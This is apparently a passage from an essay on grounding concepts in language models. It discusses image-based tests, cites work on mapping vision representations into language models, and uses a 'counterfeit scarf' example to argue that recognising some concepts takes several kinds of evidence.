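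A test with real images would be closer to perception. Merullo and colleagues found in 2023 that a linear conversion from a vision model's representations into a language model's input was often enough for the language model to write accurate captions. To test a composed concept this way, a researcher would have to keep every picture of it out of both the data used to fit the conversion and the vision model's training data. CLIP and DINOv2 had difficulty with new combinations of attributes, so a failure might be due to the vision model rather than the concept.

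Researchers would still disagree about what success meant. Harnad requires a system to recognise and handle things at roughly a human level, and matching words to photographs is a small part of that. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider image input neither necessary for reference nor sufficient, since a model might learn only patterns of pixels. They are more interested in recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects visual input to whether the robot's actions succeed.

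A picture would also be of little use for "counterfeit scarf", because a photograph of a good fake could look just like a photograph of the original. To recognise a counterfeit, a model would need the invoice, the maker's records or a close look at the stitching, and it would have to know what to look for. The test would then measure whether the model can apply the concept to many kinds of evidence, as a customs officer would have to.
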